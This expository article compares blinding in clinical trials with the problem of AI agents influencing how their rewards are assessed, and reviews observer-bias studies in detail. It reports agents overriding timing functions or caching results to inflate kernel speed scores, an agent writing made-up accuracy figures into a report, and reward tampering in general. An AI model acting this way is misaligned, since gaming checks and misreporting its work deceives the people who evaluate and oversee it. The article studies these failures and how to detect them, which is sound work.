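# Keeping an Agent from Influencing How Its Outcomes Are Assessed: Evidence from Blinding in Clinical Trials

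## The common problem in trials and in training AI agents

Blinding means keeping someone in a clinical trial from knowing which treatment a patient received. Trials use it because a person who judges how a patient fared may see the result they expect if they know the treatment. Developers who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on a score face a related problem, because a system can raise its score either by doing the task better or by affecting the process that produces the score. In both settings, the recorded result may improve while the true result does not.

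A Canadian trial in multiple sclerosis detected this because two neurologists examined every patient at every assessment, one who knew the treatment and one who did not. Some patients received weekly plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the blood, along with the drugs cyclophosphamide and prednisone. Others received the two drugs without the exchange, and a control group received a sham exchange and placebo medication. In *The impact of blinding on the results*, a reprint of their 1994 article, Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues (2001) found that the neurologists who knew the treatments recorded a benefit from plasma exchange at 6, 12 and 24 months, while the blinded neurologists recorded none. The unblinded neurologists recorded no benefit from the drugs without the exchange, so they apparently had hopes for only one of the treatments.

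The AI case comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. Engineers speed up AI models by rewriting kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 235 such tasks and scored each submission on its measured running time. Some submissions overrode the function that reports elapsed time, so that it reported a short time for a program that was no faster. The team flagged 14.5% of submissions for this and other tricks.

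An important difference between the cases is that plasma exchange did nothing to bring about the hopeful scores, because a treatment has no aim, whereas the agent's own program changed the clock. Training also selects an agent for whatever raises its score.

### What a randomised trial controls

A trial compares a treatment group with a control group, whose members receive a placebo (an inert imitation) or the standard treatment. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to these groups by chance. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to the sicker patients, and severity would then influence both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Assessing risk of bias* (Luijendijk, Page and colleagues, 2020) explains that randomisation lets researchers expect such characteristics to be spread evenly between the groups and attribute a later difference between them to the treatment,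 if there is no other bias.

Random assignment only works if the people enrolling patients cannot foresee the next assignment. A recruiter who can foresee it may hold a patient back until the preferred treatment comes up. Allocation concealment means keeping the next assignment unknown until a patient has enrolled. Medical researchers often confuse it with blinding. Schulz and Grimes (2002), in *Blinding in randomised trials*, explain that concealment protects the assignment sequence until allocation, and blinding protects it afterwards. Trialists can always conceal allocation, but blinding is not always possible, since a surgeon knows which operation he or she performed.

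The outcome assessor is the person who judges and records a patient's result. This may be a specialist brought in for the purpose, the treating doctor or, for outcomes such as pain, the patient. CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reporting trials, calls for authors to state exactly whom they blinded, such as participants, care providers, outcome assessors or data analysts. This detail is needed because "double blind" has no settled meaning and, as Schulz and Grimes point out, usually covers three groups of people. Trialists can also blind one group without the others. For example, an outsider who doesn't know which treatment a patient received can compare photographs of a skin lesion from before and after, even when everyone involved in the treatment knows what it was.

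Knowledge of the treatment can distort a trial in two ways, and blinding the assessor deals with only one of them. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient is on placebo and prescribes extra medication out of sympathy. The medication changes the patient's health, and an accurate assessor will record that change. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, call this performance bias, meaning that the groups differ in the care they get or in how patients behave. Observer bias, which they call detection bias, arises when the outcome is judged. For example, an assessor who believes in the new drug might give a patient's walking a better grade even though it hasn't improved.

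Observer bias requires some room for judgement, so it is a greater risk when assessors score depression than when they record a death, which involves hardly any judgement. For that reason, *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials*, a guide to the tool reviewers use to grade trials, warns against inferring bias from the absence of blinding alone. Reviewers still have to ask whether assessors' knowing the treatment could have affected how they assessed that particular outcome.

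### How an agent learns from a score

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that takes actions to collect reward, a number that a training algorithm uses to make those actions more or less likely. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. Training repeats a loop in which the agent acts, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores what happened, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-scored behaviour becomes more common. For a coding agent, an action might be an edit to a file, and the grader might be a set of tests with a timer.

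Textbook versions of this loop assume that the reward the agent receives always matches the true reward, an assumption that *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls secure feedback. Outside a simulation, the grader is in the same world as the agent, and the agent's actions can affect it. The paper's example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up, even though the user might never have agreed to this at the start.

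*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A reward process connects the task to the observed reward. It includes the program that computes the number, the data fed to the program and often a way for the user to correct it. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on that process. The definition excludes an agent that exploits a badly chosen score without influencing the process.

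Kernel writing also provides an example of that exclusion. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed their agents to edit only the kernel, so the agents could not change the timing code. But the timing code reused the same memory addresses for its inputs on every repetition. An agent wrote a kernel that computed the answer once, stored it under the address and returned the stored copy on later repetitions. Reported speed-ups sometimes exceeded 1,000 times, while the final legitimate kernel for the same task reached about 93 times. Nobody had interfered with the timing code, which ran as written but timed the retrieval of a stored answer instead of the computation.

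These problems need different remedies. Lin and colleagues dropped the tasks whose wording allowed a high score without a faster program. They dealt with the altered clock by adding a check that the timing functions sit at the same memory address before and after each run. A better specification would not have helped with the clock, since "run fast" was already what they wanted.

Many researchers use "reward hacking" for both gaming an evaluation and tampering with it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, uses the term this way but counts tampering (changing the code or state that determines the evaluation) separately from proxy gaming (satisfying a shallow check or metric). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise treats gaming a specification and tampering with reward as related but distinct. The two are hardest to tell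 apart when the grader is human. An agent that writes a persuasive but wrong answer may be exploiting a weakness in the grader's judgement or changing the grader's mind about what counts as good, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

### Two paths to the recorded result

The same causal structure applies to clinical trials and to training AI agents. In a trial, the treatment affects the patient's true outcome, which affects what the assessor records. Ideally, the treatment would affect the record only in this way. But it can also affect the record through the assessor's knowledge of which treatment the patient had. Luijendijk and colleagues draw this second route as an arrow from the treatment straight to the measured outcome, and they show that it produces an apparent effect even when the treatment does nothing. Judging by the blinded neurologists' assessments, the recorded benefit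 of plasma exchange came from this second route.

An agent's action corresponds to the treatment in a trial. The action changes the state of the task, and that state determines the reward. The bypass runs from the action to the grader, or to the data the grader relies on, and from there to the reward.

Blinding blocks the bypass by keeping the assessor from knowing which treatment the patient received. The assessor still examines the patient, so the treatment can still affect the assessment through the true outcome. Blinding is seldom perfect, however. In *Elucidating some common biases in randomized controlled trials using directed acyclic graphs*, Gabriel, Ocampo and Sjölander (2025) include the patient's and clinician's beliefs as separate nodes in their graphs, and observe that a treatment can shape those beliefs indirectly through how the patient feels. For example, if a patient suddenly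 improves, both may guess that the patient is on the real drug.

Decoupled feedback blocks the bypass at the agent's action by having the grader rate an action or state other than the one the agent has just taken or is in. Kumar and colleagues allow for this by letting the agent ask about hypothetical actions. Even if the agent's real action influences the grader, it cannot corrupt its own rating, because the grader is rating something else.

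NVIDIA's clock gave a false reading because of what the submission could access. Blinding in the medical sense would not have prevented this, because a timer has no expectations that could be changed by hiding which agent wrote the kernel.

Blinding in a clinical trial can also be bypassed before the evidence reaches the assessor. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes a blinded committee that decides whether a patient suffered an adverse event by reading a summary written by a researcher who knew the treatment. That researcher may overstate some details and understate others, and blinding the committee doesn't protect against this. Agents are often in the same position as the researcher, because they prepare the material that the grader sees. In one run that Thaman describes, an agent skipped training a model and wrote plausible accuracy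 figures into the report.

The Canadian trial exposed its bypass by taking two measurements, only one of which the bypass could affect. Some AI benchmarks use the same design. *SpecBench* (2026) lets an agent try to improve a public score while withholding a private one, and counts it as reward hacking when the public score improves and the private score does not.

### A treatment without an aim, an agent under selection

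A drug stays the same whatever the assessor writes down. The size of the observer bias depends on the assessor's hopes and on how much judgement the outcome requires, and it does not grow as more patients enrol. Training, by contrast, changes an agent in response to its scores. When an action raises the score by influencing the assessment rather than improving the outcome, the algorithm makes that action more likely, just as it would for honest work. A flaw in the assessment that matters little at the start of training can therefore dominate by the end, once the agent has stumbled on it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, says that reinforcement learning finds and strengthens strategies that receive high reward, and that cheating is an effective way to get it.

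Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models fits this account. The models share an architecture and their initial training on text. The model later trained mainly to imitate worked examples exploited the evaluation in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for the model later trained with reinforcement learning. Thaman acknowledges that the models' entire later training differed, so the gap is good evidence of an association but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone caused it.

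These runs were tests, and the models earned no reward from them. METR interprets such behaviour as carrying over from training, where similar conduct had been rewarded. For that reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what a model learns in training. The paper studies a separate problem, the exploitation of flawed instructions after release.

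Some people in a trial are closer parallels to the AI agent than the drug is. An investigator may have a stake in the new treatment. Luijendijk and colleagues say that an allocation sequence can be "tampered with" by recruiters who know it. Participants who expect the drug to help may report that it has. Schulz and Grimes note that people who have worked out the assignments may hide this by giving false answers when researchers test the blinding, which is the closest of these cases to strategic behavior.

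Even so, having a stake in the result seems to affect behavior less than being selected on the result. METR paid human testers according to their scores on the same kind of tasks, which gave them a reason to cheat, and it knows of one case in which a tester used the sort of exploit it saw from models. This comparison understates human cheating a little, because the testers had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

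### Odds ratios and the ratio of odds ratios

Medical researchers compare results from blinded and unblinded assessors to measure how much knowing who received the treatment changes the outcomes that assessors record. They usually compare odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. When the event is bad, such as a worsening of the disease, an odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

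Take two invented trials of the same drug, each with 100 treated patients and 100 controls.

| Assessors | Treated: worse / not worse | Control: worse / not worse | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40 / 60 | 50 / 50 | 0.67 |
| Unblinded | 30 / 70 | 50 / 50 | 0.43 |

With blinded assessors the treated group's odds are 40/60, or 0.67, and the control group's are 50/50, or 1, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. With unblinded assessors it is 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios (ROR) divides the unblinded figure by the blinded one:

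ROR = 0.43 / 0.67 = 0.64

An ROR of 1 would mean that blinding made no difference. When the event is a bad outcome, a value below 1 means that unblinded assessments exaggerate the treatment's benefit. For a good outcome, such as recovery, a value above 1 means this. An ROR of 0.64 would make an ineffective drug, whose true odds ratio is 1, appear to cut the odds of getting worse by 36%.

The figure is realistic. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, reports 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes based on a single study, though Moustgaard and colleagues later found an average of 1.01 for subjective outcomes. The reliability of any such ratio of odds ratios (ROR) depends on where the two odds ratios came from. If blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients, only the judging differed, because the treatment and care were identical,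 but if the odds ratios came from separate trials, every other difference between those trials can also affect the ROR.

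## Observer bias when blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients

In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) point out that double-blind trials may have better methods overall and more patients than trials without blinding. If double-blind trials report smaller benefits, blinding may not be the reason.

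A trial avoids most of this problem if a blinded and an unblinded assessor both judge every patient. If the treated group happened to include healthier patients, that imbalance affects both assessors' odds ratios. Performance bias largely cancels out as well, because any extra care a patient received also affects both. The ratio of the two odds ratios therefore mainly reflects the effect of knowing the treatment, plus any other differences between the assessors.

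### Twenty-one trials with yes-or-no outcomes

Few trials use this design. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, searched for trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. They found 25 among roughly 4,000 database records. Only six had published usable results from both assessors, so the reviewers wrote to the trialists and searched the website of the US Food and Drug Administration. Their final sample was 21 trials with 4,391 patients. The figure of 0.64 quoted earlier comes from this study alone.

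The trials covered conditions that included wounds, fractures, angina, facial wrinkles and suicide risk. In one trial of honey dressings for leg ulcers, nurses inspected the ulcers in person, knowing which dressing each patient had, while a blinded reviewer judged photographs. Most of the outcomes depended a good deal on the assessor's judgement, and none was as clear-cut as death.

The reviewers counted treatment failures, such as an unhealed wound, so an ROR below 1 means the unblinded assessors saw more benefit. The pooled ROR, an average that gives more weight to the more precise trials, was 0.64. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.43 to 0.96. On average, unblinded assessment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. For relative risks, which use the proportion of patients whose treatment failed instead of the odds, the exaggeration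 was 22%.

The RORs of individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and unblinded assessors were more optimistic in 15 of the 21. Some of this variation is due to chance, since several trials had only a few dozen patients, but chance alone would not readily explain all of it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues think assessors' hopes differ unpredictably from trial to trial, so they advise against using 0.64 as a correction factor. It would change a neutral assessor's results, which need no correction, and would probably correct an enthusiast's too little.

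The reviewers found no significant association between the variation and any of three possible explanations: how subjective the outcome was (P = 0.27), how involved the unblinded assessor was in the trial (P = 0.60), and how far patients who knew their treatment could sway the assessment (P = 0.52). With only 21 trials, the tests could easily have missed a real relationship. As expected, the estimated bias was larger for clearly subjective outcomes (pooled ROR 0.55, 0.32 to 0.95) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93, 0.56 to 1.54). Observer bias plausibly grows with the room for judgement, but these trials don't establish that.

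### How a few patients can change the result

Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors in both the treated and control groups, but the difference was larger among treated patients.

| Group | Failures, blinded assessors | Failures, unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Control | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

If unblinded assessors are equally generous to both groups, the effect mostly cancels out when the groups are compared. The bias comes from their extra generosity towards treated patients. In these totals, the unblinded assessors recorded 65% as many failures as the blinded assessors in the treated groups and 82% as many in the control groups. Dividing 0.65 by 0.82 gives 0.79, close to the 0.78 the reviewers got by properly pooling the trials' relative risks.

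To bring a trial's ROR back to 1, the reviewers had to reclassify a median of 2.5 patients, or 3% of those assessed, although one trial required 28%. Reclassifying so few patients can change a trial's result because the result depends on the difference between the groups' failure counts, which is usually much smaller than the number of patients.

In the invented trial described earlier, blinded assessors recorded 40 failures among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 controls, an apparent benefit of ten fewer failures and an odds ratio of 0.67. If an unblinded assessor recorded five of the treated failures as successes and agreed with the blinded assessors about everyone else, the treated group's odds would fall to 35/65 and the odds ratio to 0.54. The ROR would be 0.54 / 0.67, or 0.81, so misjudging 2.5% of the patients would exaggerate the odds ratio by 19%.

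A high rate of agreement between assessors does not rule out bias. The two assessors here agree about 97.5% of patients, which most people would take as a sign that the unblinded one was reliable. A careless unblinded assessor with no preference might instead record 11 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures in each group. Agreement would drop to 78%, but the totals would still be 40 and 50, so there would be no bias.

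| Unblinded assessor | Treated failures | Control failures | Agreement | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about the treatment | 35 | 50 | 97.5% | 0.81 |
| Careless, no preference | 40 | 50 | 78% | 1.00 |

Agreement between assessors is therefore a poor guide to observer bias. In the 12 real trials with the necessary data, the blinded and unblinded assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients. The sign of bias was that they disagreed more often in the treated groups (a median of 28% of patients) than in the control groups (a median of 16%).

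Another example is a trial of an injectable wrinkle filler, which had the largest observer bias in the 2013 review even though its wrinkle scale had an intraclass correlation of 0.87. This correlation measures agreement between assessors, with 1 being perfect. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore warn against training unblinded assessors to agree with one another as an alternative to blinding them. Assessors who hope for the same result can agree closely and still all be wrong in the same direction.

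### The multiple sclerosis trial again

The Canadian trial of plasma exchange, the best-known example of observer bias, is one of the 21 trials. Its ROR was 0.81, the same as in the invented example, with a confidence interval from 0.40 to 1.61. Reclassifying two of 140 patients would have removed the difference.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues caution that the trial's finding may be atypical, because it was inconsistent across time points and appeared for only one of the two experimental treatments. Their estimate may understate the bias because they combined the two treated groups, but its interval is too wide to distinguish observer bias from chance. The trial illustrates how unblinded assessment can lead to a false conclusion about a treatment, but it is weak evidence of how large the bias usually is.

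Noseworthy and colleagues also found that, among patients who received plasma exchange or the placebo, those who correctly guessed their treatment did not differ significantly from the others in how long they went before the treatment failed or in how many improved. This result gives no sign that patients' beliefs produced the apparent benefit, and it is consistent with the neurologists' expectations having produced it.

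### Scales and times to an event

The 2013 review covered outcomes that assessors score on a scale, such as the severity of Parkinson's disease. It pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Seven of them were also among the 21 trials in the review of yes-or-no outcomes, so the two reviews are not independent.

The trials used different scales, so the reviewers expressed each treatment's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely patients' scores spread. Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations. Unblinded assessors found a benefit 0.23 larger (interval 0.06 to 0.40), an exaggeration of 68%, though that percentage is very uncertain (interval 14% to 230%).

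The percentage also depends on the size of the treatment's true effect. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculate that a bias of 0.23 standard deviations would exaggerate a large true effect of 0.8 by 29% and a small one of 0.2 by 115%. When a treatment is weak, more than half of its apparent benefit can therefore come from assessor bias.

For outcomes such as the time until a broken bone heals or a disease worsens, trialists use the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which the event happens in the two groups. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014) identified 18 trials. Eleven of these, with subjective outcomes and 1,969 patients in total, provided hazard ratios. On average, the unblinded hazard ratio was 0.88 times the blinded one (0.69 to 1.12), a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewers considered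 this average misleading because it mixed trials with opposite biases.

In seven of the trials, which compared a new treatment with a standard control, the ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93), an exaggeration of 27%. The other four compared a new oral form of a drug with the established intravenous form for treating cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection that threatened the sight of people with AIDS. In those four, the ratio was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), so the unblinded assessors favoured the control.

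*Oral ganciclovir as maintenance treatment for cytomegalovirus retinitis in patients with AIDS* (1995) describes a trial of this kind with 123 patients. Ophthalmologists who knew the treatments examined patients' eyes and found that the infection took an average of 96 days to progress with the intravenous drug and 68 days with the oral one, a significant difference. A blinded grader who looked at photographs of the same eyes found averages of 62 and 57 days, which were not significantly different. The ophthalmologists' assessments alone would have made the oral drug look inferior.

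The ophthalmologists may have expected an intravenous drug to work better than an oral one. If so, observer bias favours whichever treatment the assessor expects to work better, which is usually but not always the new one. The 2013 review suggests that conscientious assessors may also overcompensate for the bias they suspect in themselves and so favour the control.

Separating the retinitis trials requires a judgement about what doctors expected, and reviewers could abuse that freedom by sorting trials according to their results. These reviewers had flagged the problem two years earlier, in their 2012 review, which included one retinitis trial with an extreme ROR in the control's favour. They kept that trial in the main analysis without reversing the direction of its bias. Reversing it would have changed the pooled ROR from 0.64 to 0.57.

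### What else could separate the two assessors

Knowledge of the treatment was seldom the only difference between the assessors. The reviewers looked for five possible confounders:

- a long gap between the two assessments
- assessors from different professions
- different methods of assessment, such as a photograph and an examination in person
- blinding that probably failed
- patients whom only one of the assessors had seen

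All 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes had at least one of these. Only one of the 16 trials with scales had none. Its bias of 0.22 standard deviations was close to the average, but the confidence interval included zero.

A difference in assessment methods can look like observer bias only if a method misses more in one treatment group than in the other. This could happen if, for instance, a treatment changed a wound's appearance in ways that a camera captured badly. In the ganciclovir trial, however, assessors who examined patients in person dated progression later than those who read the photographs in both groups.

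It is unclear whether differences in the assessors' methods account for some of the bias. In the six scale trials where both assessors used the same method, the bias averaged only 0.09 standard deviations and could have been zero. In the ten where the methods differed, it averaged 0.30. For yes-or-no outcomes, the RORs were closer together, at 0.72 and 0.61 respectively. The intervals overlap widely in both reviews, so Hróbjartsson and colleagues could reasonably report that the confounders made no clear difference. But there are too few trials to rule out an effect of method.

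The estimated bias was larger in the six yes-or-no trials whose blinding may have failed (ROR 0.40, 0.24 to 0.68) than in the 15 whose blinding probably held (ROR 0.81, 0.50 to 1.33). This is odd, because a blinded assessor who has worked out the treatments should judge more like the unblinded one, which would bring the ROR closer to 1. The difference may be due to chance or to some other feature of those six trials. The 15 better-blinded trials alone would not have shown a statistically significant bias.

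Publication bias is less of a worry. If trialists were more likely to publish a comparison of assessors when it found a large difference, the papers written mainly about observer bias should show the most bias. The four such papers among the 21 showed less, with a pooled ROR of 0.84, against 0.59 for the rest.

The findings may not apply to trials that have only unblinded assessors. Trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors are unusual, and 15 of the 21 tested surgery or another procedure. The results also cover only outcomes that require judgement.

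### Committees that check the investigators' verdicts

In large trials, investigators at each hospital report events such as heart attacks, and a central adjudication committee, usually blinded, decides which reports to accept. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) pooled 47 trials with 275,078 patients in which both the investigators and the committee had judged the same subjective event. The ROR was 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04), so on average the committees did not change the estimated treatment effect.

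This seems to contradict the reviews of blinded and unblinded assessors, but most of these trials could not have revealed observer bias. In 35 of the 47, the investigators were also blinded, so the committee had no distortion from knowledge of the treatment to correct.

In ten other trials, the committee considered only the events that unblinded investigators chose to report. If an investigator who believes in a drug dismisses a treated patient's chest pain as indigestion, the committee receives no report and cannot restore the missing event. It can only reject reports that should not have been made. The ROR in these trials was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27), so if anything the investigators' results favored the treatment less than the committee's did. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had excluded trials of this type from their 2012 review because the committee's verdict is not independent of the investigator's.

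In the two remaining trials, the investigators were unblinded and the committee identified events independently. Their ROR was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12). This is consistent with the reviews of dual assessment, but two trials are too few to confirm their findings.

More recent work on heart failure has the same limitation as the 35 trials with blinded investigators. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, analysed seven Novartis trials with 46,691 patients. The committees rejected between 12% and 38% of the hospitalisations for heart failure that investigators reported, but the estimated effects of treatment hardly changed. All seven trials were double-blind, so the investigators had no reason to err more in one group than the other, and their errors cancelled out like those of the careless assessor in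 the invented example. Some of the rejected reports may even have been correct, since the patients concerned later died at about the same rate as those whose hospitalisation the committee confirmed.

Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, likewise report that adjudication hardly changed the results of 14 stroke trials, with a pooled ratio of treatment effects of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10). In simulations they describe, misjudging about 2% to 6% of participants was enough to change a trial's result if the errors favoured one group, but if the errors fell at random, the investigators in one simulated trial of 5,000 patients would have had to misjudge 65% of the events. Godolphin and colleagues therefore consider adjudication less important when the investigators are blinded. Adjudication is also expensive, at roughly £2,300 for each decision that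 a committee changes.

Some of the stroke trials had unblinded investigators but showed little sign of bias. In MR CLEAN, a Dutch trial of removing clots through a catheter, a research nurse who was not formally blinded telephoned patients after 90 days to rate their disability. Blinded adjudicators then reviewed recordings of the calls. They agreed with the nurse in 80% of cases, and the odds ratios for the treatment effect were 0.63 from the nurse's ratings and 0.60 from the adjudicators'. But *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, an analysis of this trial, acknowledges that the trial was designed to detect a treatment effect, not the effects of misclassification. Also, because the nurse conducted the interviews, any influence the nurse had on patients' answers would have been present in the recordings the adjudicators rated.

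Godolphin and colleagues suggest that adjudication may have a "policing effect", in which investigators assess patients more carefully because they expect their assessments to be checked. If unblinded assessors in the dual-assessment trials also took more care for this reason, those trials would understate the bias in trials where nobody checks.

### Central review in cancer trials

Cancer trials are a better test because many are open-label, so doctors and patients know the treatment. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared assessments by local investigators with those by central reviewers who evaluated the same patients. In 92 trial reports on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, the local hazard ratio divided by the central one was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98), which means the local assessments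 exaggerated the treatment effect by 5%. In 74 reports on whether tumours shrank, the local odds ratio divided by the central one was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09).

The bias in these trials may really be small. Doctors usually judge tumours from scans, using a manual that defines growth and shrinkage, so they rely less on opinion than they would when judging a wrinkle or a wound. Funada and colleagues suggest that they found no bias for shrinkage because its assessment depends mostly on the manual's criteria.

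But Funada and colleagues give reasons to think that their figures are too low. Many trials had both kinds of assessment but published results from only one. Results from both were available in 62% of the reports for progression and 54% for shrinkage. Funada and colleagues sent 121 emails asking for missing details and received 15 replies, only one of which contained enough data. They suspect that sponsors are less willing to publish when the two assessments conflict, in which case the missing trials would show more bias than the published ones.

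The central reviewers' result also depends on the local investigators' decisions. When a local investigator decides that a patient's cancer has progressed and the central reviewers disagree, the central analysis typically treats the patient's follow-up as ending there. If the cancer progresses a month later, the central result will not include it. This can bring the central result closer to the local one and hide some of the bias. In 42 of the 114 reports, Funada and colleagues could not tell whether the central reviewers were blinded, so in some of the comparisons both sets of doctors may have known the treatment.

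## Observer bias estimated by comparing blinded with unblinded trials

Few trials have both a blinded and an unblinded assessor, but thousands have one or the other. Most research on blinding therefore compares blinded trials with unblinded trials of the same kind of treatment. Researchers call such a comparison a meta-epidemiological study when it covers many treatments. It can cover much more of medicine than the trials with two assessors can, but the blinded and unblinded trials may also differ in other ways.

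### How the comparison works

These studies start from meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of several trials on the same question. There are usually four steps:

1. Collect meta-analyses that include at least one blinded and one unblinded trial.
2. Find out whom each trial blinded, usually from its published report.
3. Within each meta-analysis, divide the odds ratio from the unblinded trials by the odds ratio from the blinded trials to get an ROR.
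4. Average the RORs across the meta-analyses, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

The third step is to compare only trials that address the same clinical question. Comparing all unblinded trials with all blinded ones would largely mean comparing surgery and psychotherapy, which are hard to blind, with pills, which are easy to blind. For this reason, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* excluded studies that compared trials across different treatments.

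Suppose that in a meta-analysis of a migraine drug, the unblinded trials give an odds ratio of 0.60 and the blinded trials give 0.75. The ratio of these odds ratios (ROR) is 0.80, so the unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit by 20%. In a second hypothetical meta-analysis, of a knee brace, the odds ratios are 0.88 and 0.80, and the ROR is 1.10. Researchers average RORs on a logarithmic scale, so that RORs of 0.5 and 2 average to 1. With equal weights, the average for these two meta-analyses is 0.94, which describes neither the drug nor the brace well.

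Larger studies therefore also estimate how much the bias varies. Moustgaard and colleagues used a model by Welton and colleagues that treats the result of an unblinded trial as a sum:

log odds ratio of an unblinded trial = log odds ratio it would have had with blinding + bias

The model describes the bias with three numbers:

- *b*, the average bias across all the meta-analyses. Its exponential is the average ROR.
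- φ (phi), the standard deviation of the bias from one meta-analysis to another. It is large if blinding matters more for some clinical questions than for others.
- κ (kappa), the standard deviation of the bias among trials in the same meta-analysis. It shows up as extra scatter in the results of the unblinded trials.

If the biases follow a bell curve, about 95% of unblinded trials have an ROR between exp(*b* − 1.96√(φ² + κ²)) and exp(*b* + 1.96√(φ² + κ²)).

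To include trials that measure outcomes on a scale, researchers multiply a difference measured in standard deviations by 1.81, which gives the approximate logarithm of an odds ratio. This converts the bias of 0.23 standard deviations in trials with two assessors to an ROR of 0.66, close to the 0.64 for yes-or-no outcomes.

### Earlier estimates, from trials that were not double-blind

In a landmark 1995 study, Schulz and colleagues found that trials reported larger benefits if they lacked double blinding or had inadequate allocation concealment. Other researchers later pooled their data with two similar collections. Comparing unblinded with blinded trials, they found an ROR of 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93) in 32 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes and 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10) in 44 with objective ones, a pattern that observer bias would produce (Sterne, 2012).

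In 2012, a larger project called BRANDO combined seven collections, including those three, and removed the overlaps, leaving 234 meta-analyses with 1,973 trials. The same group then assembled a new collection for a study called ROBES, described in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017). ROBES covered 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses, and 144 of those meta-analyses had the mix of trials needed to study blinding. It used the risk-of-bias judgements that Cochrane's reviewers had already recorded for each trial.

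The RORs below are adjusted for other features of the trials' design, such as allocation concealment.

| Outcome | BRANDO: no double blinding, or unclear | ROBES: high or unclear risk of bias from lack of blinding |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.86 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.94) |
| Death | 1.07 (0.78 to 1.48) | 0.87 (0.73 to 1.03) |
| Other objective outcomes | 0.91 (0.64 to 1.33) | 0.95 (0.79 to 1.12) |
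| Subjective outcomes | 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95) |

Researchers often cite *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) for its estimates that trials without double blinding exaggerate odds ratios by 8% overall and by 23% when the outcome is subjective. Neither estimate adds much to BRANDO, because the 23% is BRANDO's own result and the 8% comes from pooling BRANDO with one other study. The interval for the 8% estimate also includes no effect (ROR 0.92, 0.74 to 1.14).

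A trial that is not double-blind may have unblinded patients, doctors, assessors or all of them, so none of these estimates separates observer bias from performance bias. Before adjustment, the ROBES result for deaths was 0.83 (0.72 to 0.97), the same average as for subjective outcomes. Observer bias can hardly explain a difference in deaths, so doctors who knew the treatments may have cared for the two groups differently, or the unblinded trials may have had other faults.

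### MetaBLIND

Moustgaard and colleagues designed MetaBLIND to separate the groups of people that the term "double blind" combines. They screened all 1,042 Cochrane reviews published or updated between February 2013 and February 2014. Two researchers independently used each trial's publications to classify whom it had blinded, and the team wrote to some trialists when the publications were unclear. The final set had 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials, and blinding remained unclear in only 6% of the trials.

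The team matched each group to outcomes that that group's knowledge of the treatment could affect. For example, if patients know their treatment but a blinded observer records the outcome, any bias should come from the patients' behaviour or care rather than from the assessment.

| Who was unblinded | Outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | ROR (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 18 (132) | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
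| Patients | Reported by blinded observers | 14 (95) | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Care providers | Providers' decisions, such as readmission | 29 (173) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Care providers | Reported by blinded observers or patients | 13 (91) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
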